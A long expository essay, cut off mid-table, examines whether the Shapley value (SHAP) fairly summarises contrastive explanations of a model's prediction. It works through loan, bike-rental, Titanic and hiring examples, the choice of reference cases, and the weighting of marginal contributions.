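# Whether the Shapley value is a sensible summary of all possible contrastive explanations of a prediction

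## The Shapley value and the objection to averaging contrasts

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the contributors who jointly produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by acting together. In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers began using it to explain a model's prediction by dividing the prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version, SHAP, gave its name to a family of methods and to widely used software.

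The Shapley value averages many comparisons. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) objected that each comparison is itself a small explanation and that people care about only some of them, so an average of them all may be a poor summary. To judge this objection, we need to know exactly what the Shapley value averages and how it weights each comparison.

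### Models, features and attributions

A model here is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debt and payment history and return the estimated probability that the applicant will default on a loan. Many current models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model, so people who build or are affected by these models want a shorter explanation of how the model produced a prediction.

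An attribution is one such account, and it gives each feature a number for its share of the prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also uses loans as an illustration, in which applicants learn from the attributions how influential each feature was in their own case. Debt may account for most of one person's predicted risk and almost none of another's.

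Consider a model with only two features, whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether the applicant has high debt. It makes these predictions:

| Missed payment | High debt | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | 15% |
| no | yes | 10% |
| yes | yes | 40% |

The applicant in the last row wants to know why their prediction is 40%. The applicant in the first row is the reference, whose values replace those of any feature treated as absent. A different reference would change the attributions, but we keep this one fixed for now. The two predictions differ by 35 percentage points, and the task is to decide how much of that difference to attribute to the missed payment and how much to the debt.

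One way is to start at the reference and switch the features one at a time. If the missed payment goes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 15%, adding 10 points, and the debt then adds the remaining 25. If the debt goes first, it adds only 5 points, and the missed payment adds 30. Both calculations are correct and account for all 35 points, but the missed payment's contribution is three times as large in the second. They differ because the two features interact, raising the risk by 35 points together when their separate effects add up to only 15.

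Some vocabulary makes it easier to state the general rule. A coalition is a set of features that take their actual values while the remaining features count as absent. The marginal contribution of a feature to a coalition is the change in the model's output when that feature joins it. An ordering is a sequence in which the features join one at a time until all are present. The Shapley value of a feature is its marginal contribution averaged over all orderings, with equal weight on each:

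| Ordering | Missed payment adds | High debt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment, then debt | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| debt, then missed payment | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 | 35 |

So the missed payment receives 20 points and the debt 15.

### The formula and its weights

For $n$ features, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in coalition $S$ take their actual values and the others take their reference values. Let $S_{i,\pi}$ be the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. There are $n!$ orderings, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

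$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{i,\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{i,\pi})\big].$$

Many orderings produce the same comparison, because a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features came before it and not on the sequence in which they came. Grouping the duplicates gives an equivalent formula with one term per coalition:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

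Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

The Shapley value weights all orderings equally, but with more than two features this gives comparisons unequal weights. With $n$ features, each coalition size gets a total weight of $1/n$, which the coalitions of that size share equally. With three features, a feature's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, its contributions to the two single-feature coalitions have weight 1/6 each, and its contribution to the remaining pair has weight 1/3. With ten features, the weights of a feature's 512 marginal contributions vary much more, from 1/10 when it joins first or last to 1/1260 when it joins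 a particular group of four. The individual comparisons with the most weight are those that start from the reference case or end at the actual case.

These weights have a natural interpretation in game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and a number of peasants own no land. The peasants produce nothing without land, so the landlord's marginal worth is the whole crop that the peasants already in the coalition can grow. This is zero if the landlord arrives first and largest if the landlord arrives last. The value averages the landlord's marginal worth over all these positions.

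### The axioms that single it out

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, which the literature calls axioms. Applied to features, they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference between the actual prediction and the reference prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get equal shares.
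- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets a share of zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Lists of the axioms differ in length. The original list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has only three because its version of efficiency already implies that a dummy gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues also list three, because they treat efficiency as part of what it means to allocate a total.

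The loan example shows how the axioms determine a unique answer. The 35-point game is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, 10 points appear whenever the missed payment is present. Debt is a dummy in that game, so the missed payment gets all 10. In the second, 5 points appear whenever high debt is present, and debt gets all 5. In the third, the remaining 20 points appear only when both features are present. The two features are interchangeable in that game, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 10 each. By additivity, each feature's shares sum to its total, which is 20 for the missed payment and 15 for the debt. The general proof uses the same method with more games.

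Symmetry and additivity each rule out other ways to divide the total. Without symmetry, a rule could always put the missed payment first and report 10 and 25, which still add up to 35, and it would meet the other axioms. Without additivity, a rule could give dummies nothing and split the total equally among the other features, here 17.5 points each. Kumar and colleagues discuss this rule and report that the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms, because the sum of two games doesn't have a very clear meaning.

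Game theory offers a partial answer to that complaint. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, reports Young's 1985 result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. This requirement replaces both additivity and the dummy axiom. So someone who wants shares that depend only on marginal contributions, add up and treat equal features equally has no other option, whatever they think of additivity. But the theorem does not establish that an explanation of a prediction ought to be a division into shares at all, and Kumar and colleagues go on to press that point with work on how people explain things to one another.

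### Contrastive explanation, foils and selectivity

Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, defended the view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. But an event has many causes, and most of them make bad explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a fire. Oxygen and a spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. Part of Lipton's solution is that people who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative that did not happen. Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil.

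Changing the foil can change the right answer. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when another drought-stricken country did not. A lack of food reserves might explain that. Lipton proposed, roughly, that we explain a contrast by finding something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

The loan example fits this pattern, and its two explanations don't compete. The missed payment explains why the applicant got 40% rather than the 10% of someone with the same debt, and the debt explains why the applicant got 40% rather than the 15% of someone who had also missed a payment.

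*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this work to the attention of machine-learning researchers by surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Two of its main findings are that explanations are contrastive, even when the person asking leaves the foil unstated, and that they are selective, in that people tend to cite only a few of an event's causes. Miller writes that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and are adept at picking out one or two causes as the explanation.

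Not everyone accepts the contrastive view. Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber recognise plain questions with no implicit foil, which people ask because they are curious how a fact fits into the world. Lipton held that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" would mean giving all the causes of P, which Miller considers not very useful to the person asking. A list of attributions for every feature looks more like an answer to that broad question than to one about a single foil.

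### The objection in four premises

Kumar and colleagues describe two ways to read Shapley values as contrastive explanations. In the first, the whole list of values is a single answer. For example, a prediction is 40% rather than 5% because the missed payment added 20 points and the debt added 15. In the second, each marginal contribution is a separate answer, and a Shapley value is an average of such answers. They object to the second reading because it is "not clear" that averaging "all possible contrastive explanations" for a set of foils is a sensible way to summarise information, and they cite Miller for the claim that some contrasts mean more to people than others. Their example is a beetle whose long wings require warmth and either of two mutations.

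The passage is brief and leaves some of its steps implicit. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each marginal contribution answers a contrastive question.
2. The Shapley value averages these answers by a fixed rule that takes no account of who asks.
3. People find only some contrasts meaningful.
4. A sensible summary must respect that selection.

If all four claims hold, the Shapley value is not in general a sensible summary of the contrastive explanations it averages. But the claims are of different kinds and need different kinds of support.

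The second premise is mathematical and can be checked against the formula, in which the weights depend only on the number of features and the size of the coalition. The first premise is only partly mathematical. A marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs, but whether that difference answers a question somebody would ask is a matter of interpretation. Kumar and colleagues word the question as why one should choose a model with feature $i$ and the features in $S$ over a model with $S$ alone, which suits a model builder better than a loan applicant.

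The third premise is an empirical claim about which comparisons people find meaningful. It goes a little beyond the finding that Kumar and colleagues cite for it, because selectivity, as Miller describes it, is about which causes people mention. The two are related, since Miller reports that people select causes mainly by looking at the differences between the fact and the foil. But evidence that people name only one or two causes of an event does not by itself show which coalitions they would find it natural to compare.

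The fourth premise concerns what a summary ought to do, so neither a theorem nor an experiment can settle it alone. Whether it holds may well depend on the purpose of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues raise the objection while discussing explanations that people are owed as a matter of dignity and fair procedure. They treat separately the applicant who wants to know how to get a better result and the developer who wants to know whether a model is acceptable. A premise about respecting what people select is more plausible for the applicant who is owed an explanation than for, say, an engineer looking for faults.

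The argument also depends on interaction between features. Suppose the applicant with both problems had a predicted risk of 20% instead of 40%. The missed payment would then add 10 points and the debt 5 in either order, so the choice and weighting of contrasts would make no difference. Kumar and colleagues show that the same holds for any linear model with independent features, because every marginal contribution of a feature equals its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its average value. The objection to averaging doesn't apply in such cases, though one can still make the weaker objection that the list covers every feature when people want to hear about one or two. The objection to averaging does apply to the original figures, where the missed payment's Shapley value is 20 points even though it adds either 10 or 30 points to every coalition.

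### The opening reply

A defender of the Shapley value can first argue that there are often too many contrasts to read. Two features produce only four marginal contributions, but ten produce 5,120. Some rule has to reduce these to something shorter, and the complaint that the Shapley value loses information would apply to any such rule.

The second part of the reply concerns the choice of equal weights. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Why did the distribution change?*, where they attributed a change in a probability distribution, such as a shift in a retailer's inventory levels, to the causal mechanisms behind it. They replaced the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time, but the amount attributed to each mechanism depended on the order of replacement, which put the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". They used the Shapley value because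 it treats all orderings alike and so removes the arbitrary choice.

The same reasoning applies to single predictions. A bank could stress the missed payment by reporting the ordering in which the payment adds 30 points, or play it down by reporting the ordering in which it adds 10, without misstating anything about the model. A fixed average removes that discretion, which matters most when a bank has to publish attributions without knowing who will read them.

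I think the reply is weaker as a defence of these particular weights in every case. In Shapley's setting, the average has a probabilistic meaning. Hart describes the value as an evaluation a player makes before knowing which coalition will form, much as one might evaluate a gamble. But an explanation comes after the prediction. The applicant has both the debt and the missed payment, and no coalition formed at random, so the weights can only express neutrality between orderings.

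Neutrality is attractive when there is no reason to prefer one ordering, but sometimes the person asking has given a reason. Suppose an applicant already knows that the debt counts against her and asks how much the missed payment added on top of it. The answer is 30 points, and the Shapley value of 20 understates it by a third. The defender can accept this and refer her to that one marginal contribution, while keeping the Shapley value for readers who have not said which contrast they want.

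## Which alternative case a prediction is compared with

The loan calculations so far used one reference, an applicant with no missed payment and low debt. People who run SHAP usually compare with many cases. They supply a sample of past cases, and the software fills in absent features with values from that sample and averages the resulting predictions. The foil is the output when every feature is absent, which is the average prediction over the sample. Together, the Shapley values explain why the model made this prediction rather than the reference prediction, so changing the reference changes which contrast they explain.

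Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, discuss this choice under the heading "Compared to what?" Common choices in the methods they survey are an input of all zeros, the average input, cases drawn from the training data, and an input made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices and that studies should report which choices they made.

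### The average prediction as a foil

Kumar and colleagues write the usual contrast as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the actual prediction and E(f(x)) is the average one. They doubt that the average is a good alternative to compare the prediction with. People tend to ask for an explanation when an outcome differs from what they expected, and someone who understands the situation may have no reason to expect the average, because there may be no possible case with that prediction.

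In the loan model, suppose a quarter of applicants have neither a missed payment nor high debt, a quarter have only a missed payment, a quarter have only high debt, and a quarter have both. The average predicted risk is 17.5%, but the model can only output 5%, 10%, 15% or 40%. The mismatch is worse if the model simply approves (1) or refuses (0). If it approves 60% of applicants, the average output is 0.6. A refused applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than approved, but 0.6 corresponds to neither decision.

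Even when some cases have the average prediction, it may be the wrong one to compare with. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) mentions a person who wants to know why she received an average credit score instead of a better one. Her attributions relative to the average sum to zero. Some may be positive and others negative, but together they explain the difference between her score and the average, whereas she asked about the difference between her score and a higher one.

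The average can still be a useful comparison for a lender, because it is the single guess with the smallest expected squared error before the lender knows anything about an applicant. A lender who thinks in terms of base rates might reasonably ask how the facts of a case moved the estimate away from that guess, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that no applicant has a predicted risk of 17.5%. But that question suits someone who looks at the whole portfolio, and an applicant is more likely to have a particular kind of person or outcome in mind.

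### What a single reference leaves out

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, start from the simplest kind of comparison, with one reference case. Write $x$ for the actual case and $r$ for the reference. For a coalition $S$, the composite input $z(x,r,S)$ takes its values from $x$ for the features in $S$ and from $r$ for all the others. The worth of the coalition is

$$v_{x,r}(S)=f(z(x,r,S))-f(r),$$

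which is how far the coalition moves the model's output from the reference prediction. The Shapley values of this game add up to $f(x)-f(r)$.

A single reference already does some selecting. If the actual case and the reference have the same value for a feature, the composite input is the same whether or not that feature has joined the coalition. Every marginal contribution of the feature is therefore zero, and so is its Shapley value. This is how the attributions for the applicant with a predicted risk of 40% depend on the reference:

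| Reference applicant | Reference prediction | Missed payment | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 5% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| high debt only | 10% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| missed payment only | 15% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| both problems | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the reference applicant has the same high debt, so the missed payment gets all 30 points. In the third, the reference applicant has also missed a payment, so the debt gets all 25 points.

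These two rows closely match Lipton's difference condition, which asks for a cause of the fact with no corresponding cause in the case of the foil. One of his examples concerns paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis if only Smith had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of Smith's illness. Single-reference Shapley values have a counterpart to each half of the condition, since a feature gets a nonzero share only if the model responds to it and its value differs between the two cases. The main difference is that Lipton's condition is about causes in the world, while the attributions concern only a model's inputs.

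Lipton notes that there will seldom be just one causal difference between fact and foil, and he leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several. The Shapley value offers a way to handle such cases. In the first row of the table, where the applicants differ in both features, it divides the 35 points between the features. Lipton's difference condition doesn't require shares that add up to the total, so whether this is the right way to complete his account remains open.

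A feature with a share of zero may still strongly affect the other shares. The missed payment is worth 30 points against the second reference only because both applicants have high debt. If both had low debt, it would be worth 10. Shared features act as background conditions, like the oxygen in Lipton's example of the fire. A reader who sees a zero next to "debt" could easily conclude that debt is harmless.

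People can keep a feature out of an explanation by choosing a reference that has the same value for it. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a refused applicant a reference that matches her on features she cannot change, such as age, so that the attributions cover only what she could act on. Watson makes a similar point about someone who wants to be compared with people in her own age range and income bracket. In that comparison, age and income get shares of exactly zero only if their values match exactly or the model treats all values within the range or bracket alike.

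The objection's second premise is that the Shapley value averages contrasts by a fixed rule, regardless of who asks. This is true of the weights on coalitions, but the person asking can choose the reference, and therefore which features can receive a share.

### Averaging over many references

Merrick and Taly's main result concerns what happens when the references come from a distribution $D$, such as all past applicants. The worth of a coalition is now an average over references:

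$$v_{x,D}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[f(z(x,r,S))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[f(r)\big].$$

The proof takes two steps. First, the difference between two averages is the average of the differences, so $v_{x,D}(S)$ equals the average of $v_{x,r}(S)$ over all references $r$. The game against the distribution is therefore a weighted sum of single-reference games, in which each weight is the probability of that reference. Second, the Shapley value satisfies linearity, which extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums: each player's share in a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of its shares in the separate games. It follows that

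$$\phi_i(v_{x,D})=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[\phi_i(v_{x,r})\big].$$

In words, the Shapley values against a distribution are the average of the Shapley values against each reference in it.

The objection that a sum of two games has no clear meaning is weaker here because the games share a model and an actual case and differ only in the reference. The result also does not depend on accepting additivity as a principle of fairness. The Shapley formula is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so averaging the outputs first gives the same attributions as averaging the attributions afterwards.

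Suppose the bank uses the two middle rows of the table as references, with equal weight. The average attributions are 15 points for the missed payment and 12.5 for the debt. Calculating the attributions directly from the average outputs gives the same values. With no features present, the average output is 12.5%. If the missed payment is added first, the composite inputs have predictions of 40% and 15%, which average 27.5%, an increase of 15 points. If it is added second, the average rises from 25% to 40%, also an increase of 15 points.

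But these figures do not answer a question anyone asked. The missed payment accounts for 30 points when the applicant is compared with someone who has the same debt, and for none when the comparison is with someone who has also missed a payment. The figure of 15 helps explain why the predicted risk is 40% rather than 12.5%, but no applicant has a predicted risk of 12.5%. All the loss comes from mixing references, because the missed payment adds 15 points wherever it comes in the ordering of the features.

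A typical SHAP value involves two averages, one over orderings and one over references. Kumar and colleagues object to the average over orderings, but a similar objection applies to the average over references. If all four types of applicant serve as references, the attributions fall to 12.5 and 10 points, partly because a quarter of the comparisons are with applicants who have exactly the same problems. Unlike the average over orderings, the average over references is easy to avoid, either by picking a single reference or by reporting the attributions separately for different groups of references.

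### Case studies on bike rentals, income and loans

Merrick and Taly tested how much the second average can hide. They trained three models with five features each and examined one prediction from each.

The first model predicts hourly bike rentals, and the prediction was 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening. Against all the data, where the average prediction is 151, temperature received an attribution of 47 rentals and the hour of the day only 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. To see why the average was so small, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the references into five groups with similar attributions:

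| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| all references | 151 | 3 | 47 |

The hour added 140 rentals relative to one group and subtracted 247 relative to another. Nine in the evening is a much better time for rentals than some hours and much worse than others, and these effects almost cancel. A reader who saw only the overall figure of 3 would think the time of day hardly mattered.

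The second model estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave a surprisingly low probability to a well-educated person, and the average attribution to education was −0.01. This person resembled 55.3% of the references, which also had low predictions. Their attributions were near zero, so they mainly diluted the average. The attribution to education was −0.47 against a group with 2.1% of the references and 0.08 against a group with 28%. The attribution to capital gains averaged −0.03 overall but −0.70 against a group with 4.4% of the references and an average prediction of 0.99. Over 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, so only a few comparisons give the feature a large attribution.

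For the third model, which predicts loan defaults, they changed which applications the prediction was compared with instead of sorting the resulting explanations. The model gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, which led to a rejection. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each received 0.00. When they used only accepted applications as references, the average reference score fell to 0.05. Recently opened accounts still came first, with 0.11, but the other three features now received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Together, these three features, which had seemed irrelevant, accounted for about a third of the difference. A rejected borrower presumably wants to know what set her apart from people who got a loan, so it makes sense to leave other rejected borrowers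 out of the comparison.

These results show that averaging over references can mislead, but not how often it does. Merrick and Taly chose the income and loan cases because the predictions were counterintuitive. They chose the bike prediction because it was near the middle of the model's range, where one would expect positive and negative attributions to cancel most. They chose the number of clusters arbitrarily, and a different number would give different groups.

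They recommend plotting the attributions for the separate references before relying on their mean, or at least checking the variance or interquartile range, to confirm that the mean is a good summary. This takes little extra computation, because software that computes single-reference attributions already produces the numbers needed.

They distinguish this spread from uncertainty in the mean itself. With 100 randomly chosen references, the average for the hour in the bike model was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Using more references makes the mean more precise, but large effects still cancel in it, so the precise figure of 3 is as misleading as before.

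A sample of 100 references is common in practice, but Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that it often gives unstable explanations. They ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same case with different samples of references. In one example, the first run attributed a loan refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while the second attributed it mainly to savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history. The instability persisted even when the model was confident in its prediction. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control how the software samples coalitions, so some of the instability may come from that sampling rather than from the references. Either way, an applicant who receives only one list cannot tell that another run would have given her a different one.

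### Norms and the choice of references

Merrick and Taly justify contrastive references with psychological work on what people regard as normal. Their main source is *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986), whose second author is the psychologist Dale Miller, not the author of the survey on explanation. On this theory, someone who asks why an event happened is usually surprised by it and wants to know how it differs from a more normal alternative. People construct the norm after the event, from similar occasions they remember and alternatives they imagine, so the same event can evoke different norms in different people.

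In an example that Kahneman and Miller take from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Kahneman and Miller suggest that the two don't really disagree. The wife remembers many days when her husband had the ulcer but no indigestion, so she wants to know what was different about today. The doctor compares him with other patients. If it takes both the ulcer and the parsnips to cause indigestion, single-reference Shapley values give the same two answers. The parsnips get the whole attribution when the reference is the husband on an ordinary day, and the ulcer gets it when the reference is a healthy person who ate parsnips.

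They also report an experiment in which student nurses and graduate nurses explained why they chose nursing. The students more often mentioned attractions of the profession, and the graduates more often mentioned their own qualities. This difference disappeared when the question named the alternative. Most people in both groups talked about nursing when asked why they chose it rather than another profession, but about themselves when asked why they chose it when most of their friends had not. This is good evidence that an unstated foil can change an explanation, and it supports Merrick and Taly's view that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. In their example, a student whose essay received a B+ from grading software should see it compared with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole pool.

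Norm theory is still compatible with some averaging. Kahneman and Miller describe a norm as an aggregate of several alternatives that come to mind together, which is closer to a distribution of references than to a single foil. But this aggregate differs from an average over a dataset. Its elements, perhaps only half a dozen, share whatever features of the event people treat as fixed. Those that come to mind more readily count for more, and the most normal value is the most available one, which may not be the mean. A loan officer who mostly sees applicants with a predicted risk of 5% and occasionally one with 40% would probably regard 5% as normal, even though the average is higher.

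The theory also applies to features with common values. Merrick and Taly describe an imaginary hiring model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. In the applicant pool, 90% are men and half are good lifters. When all applicants serve as references, a man who lifts well gets an attribution of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Merrick and Taly count this against the method because the model treats the two features symmetrically. But Kahneman and Miller hold that people do not cite a default value as a cause, and in a pool that is 90% male, lifting is arguably the natural explanation for this man's recommendation. Kahneman and Miller add that a common value is not always a default, since people readily explain odd driving by the driver's being elderly or young, though such drivers are not rare. Someone checking the model for discrimination would want more emphasis on sex.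 With only the female applicants as references, being male and lifting get 0.5 each, because none of the women are good lifters. With an imaginary woman who lifts well as the reference, being male gets the full attribution of 1.

### Three ways to fill in absent features

After choosing a population to compare with, the user still has to decide whether the replacement values for an absent feature should depend on the features that are present. For example, if the missed payment is present and the debt is absent, the replacement debts can be drawn from the whole population or only from people in it who also missed a payment.

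Marginal filling draws the debt from all applicants, whether or not they missed a payment. This is the method that the formulas above describe. Conditional filling draws it only from applicants who also missed a payment, and who may tend to have more debt. Interventional filling draws it from the distribution that would result if something made people miss a payment. If debt causes missed payments and not the reverse, forcing a missed payment would leave debts as they were, so here the interventional distribution is the same as the marginal one even though the conditional one differs. (Some authors, including Kumar and colleagues, call marginal filling "interventional" because it intervenes on the model's inputs. The word here refers to interventions in the world, as in Watson's paper.)

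Watson writes that none of the three is better in general and that each is "the right answer to a different question". Marginal filling suits an auditor who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, but it can create impossible cases, such as teenage grandmothers. Conditional filling avoids these and suits questions about what can be learned from the features together, if there is enough data to estimate how they are related. Interventional filling suits someone planning a change in the real world, but requires causal knowledge that people rarely have in full.

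Marginal and conditional filling can give different results in the hiring example. Suppose the model uses only whether an applicant is male, and every good lifter in the pool is a man. Marginal filling gives a man who lifts well 0.10 for being male and nothing for lifting. Conditional filling gives him 0.05 for each. Merrick and Taly regard the second result as a mistake because the model never uses lifting. Kumar and colleagues point out that such credit can help expose proxies, which are features that stand in for others. Both positions are reasonable, since lifting well does not affect the recommendation but does reveal that the applicant is a man.

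Merrick and Taly's decomposition does not extend to conditional filling in general. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the conditional method as a process of elimination. Whenever a feature joins the coalition, the method discards all cases in the data that differ from the actual case on that feature. The set of references therefore changes between coalitions, so the result is no longer an average of complete comparisons, each with one fixed person. At the extreme, if each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, the first feature to join eliminates everyone else and is credited with the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. After averaging over orderings, all features get equal shares, however the model uses them.

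Interventional filling can also change the result considerably. Watson modelled the risk scores that the COMPAS program gives criminal defendants, and assumed that race can influence other features, such as the number of earlier offences. Race then received larger attributions than with marginal filling, which captures only race's direct effect on the score. The reliability of these larger attributions depends on the causal assumption.

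The choice of comparison changes the attributions, but there is less evidence that it helps people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including one that takes its references only from cases with chosen model outputs. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, no version made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, although the explanations did make people more confident. These results are a reason for caution about using attributions as a decision aid. However, the participants had to judge whether each case was risky and did not start from a contrastive question of their own, so the study did not test whether a well-chosen reference helps someone who already knows which alternative she wants to compare with.

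## What each marginal contribution compares

With a single reference, the Shapley value averages only over orderings. Each marginal contribution is then a difference between two outputs, and the objection's first premise is that each difference answers a contrastive question.

Kumar and colleagues word the question as a choice between a model with a given feature and one without it. They link it to stepwise selection, in which a developer adds features to a model one at a time and keeps those that improve it. This wording literally fits some uses of the Shapley value, such as an early method, described in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), that trained a separate model for every subset of the features. But SHAP usually explains one prediction of one finished model, so there is no second model to choose.

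### Two composite inputs

For a single prediction, the two sides of the comparison are different inputs to the same model. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalition $S$ is

$$f(z(x,r,S\cup\{i\}))-f(z(x,r,S)).$$

The reference prediction $f(r)$ cancels out, which leaves the outputs for two composite inputs that are identical except for feature $i$.

Suppose the loan model also uses how long applicants have held their jobs. Our applicant has a new job, and the reference applicant has a long-standing one. The debt's contribution to the coalition that contains only the missed payment then compares two people who both have a missed payment and a long-standing job, but one has high debt and the other has low debt.

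The first premise holds in the sense that the debt fully explains any difference between these two outputs, since nothing else differs. But a contrastive question asks why P happened rather than Q, and here neither happened, because the applicant has a new job and both outputs are for someone without one. Of the debt's marginal contributions, only the one to the coalition of all the other features compares her actual prediction with another output. The others are contrastive explanations of other outputs.

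### The two ends of an ordering

When a feature joins first, its contribution compares the reference case with the same case changed only in that feature. In the two-feature loan model, a missed payment on an otherwise clean record raises the risk from 5% to 15%. When a feature joins last, its contribution compares the actual case with the same case with that feature at its reference value. This is the but-for contrast. But for the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 10% instead of 40%, a difference of 30 points.

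An applicant might ask about the but-for contrast, while a lender who wants to know how much a missed payment matters on its own might ask about the contribution from joining first. Some explanation methods report only one of the two. Occlusion, for example, blanks out part of an image and measures how much the output changes, which is a but-for contrast. Covert and colleagues note that such methods put all their weight on a single marginal contribution and so neglect complex interactions. These methods need only about one extra output per feature, but their values don't generally add up to the difference being explained. In the loan example, that difference is 35 points, but the but-for contrasts add up to 55 and the contributions from joining first add up to 15.

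A feature's marginal contribution can be very different when it joins first than when it joins last. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the output is the cube of the sum of two features, which are 5 and 1 in the actual case and both 0 in the reference. The second feature adds 1 if it joins first and 91 if it joins last. Its Shapley value is 46, which is not close to either.

A marginal contribution can also mislead without any averaging over orderings. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature and the output $2-(x-1)^2$. For someone with $x=1$, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum. The Shapley value compares their output only with the average, so it doesn't show what the output would be at another value of $x$.

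### The questions in between

With two features, every marginal contribution lies at one end of an ordering. With three or more, some compare two composite inputs that are neither the actual case nor the reference. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give an example from a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. These are the contributions of his three features, in percentage points, relative to the average prediction:

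| Method | Male | Second class | Aged two |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex, then class, then age | −19 | −7 | 81 |
| sex, then age, then class | −19 | 48 | 27 |
| SHAP | −9 | 24 | 41 |

Second class lowers the prediction by 7 points in one ordering and raises it by 48 in the other. The 48 is the but-for contrast, which compares this boy with a two-year-old boy whose class is unspecified. The −7 comes from a comparison that leaves out the passenger's age, so it mostly concerns adult men. It describes the model correctly, but it's hard to see how it helps explain why a two-year-old was likely to survive. With three features, the but-for contrast has a weight of one third, so it contributes 16 of the 24 points that SHAP gives to second class.

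People sometimes ask about the comparisons in between. Suppose the applicant with the new job plans to apply again in a few years, when her job will be long-standing but the missed payment will still be on her record. To find out how much her debt will matter then, she needs its contribution to the coalition that contains only the missed payment. A developer looking for interactions may want many such comparisons. But an applicant would usually want only a few, and the number of possible comparisons grows very quickly with the number of features.

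### How much weight each contrast gets

With $d$ features, each feature has $2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others. Only one of those coalitions contains all the other features, so the but-for contrast gets the whole $1/d$ that each coalition size receives. With four features, the weights are:

| Other features present | Number of contrasts | Weight of each | Total weight |
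|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
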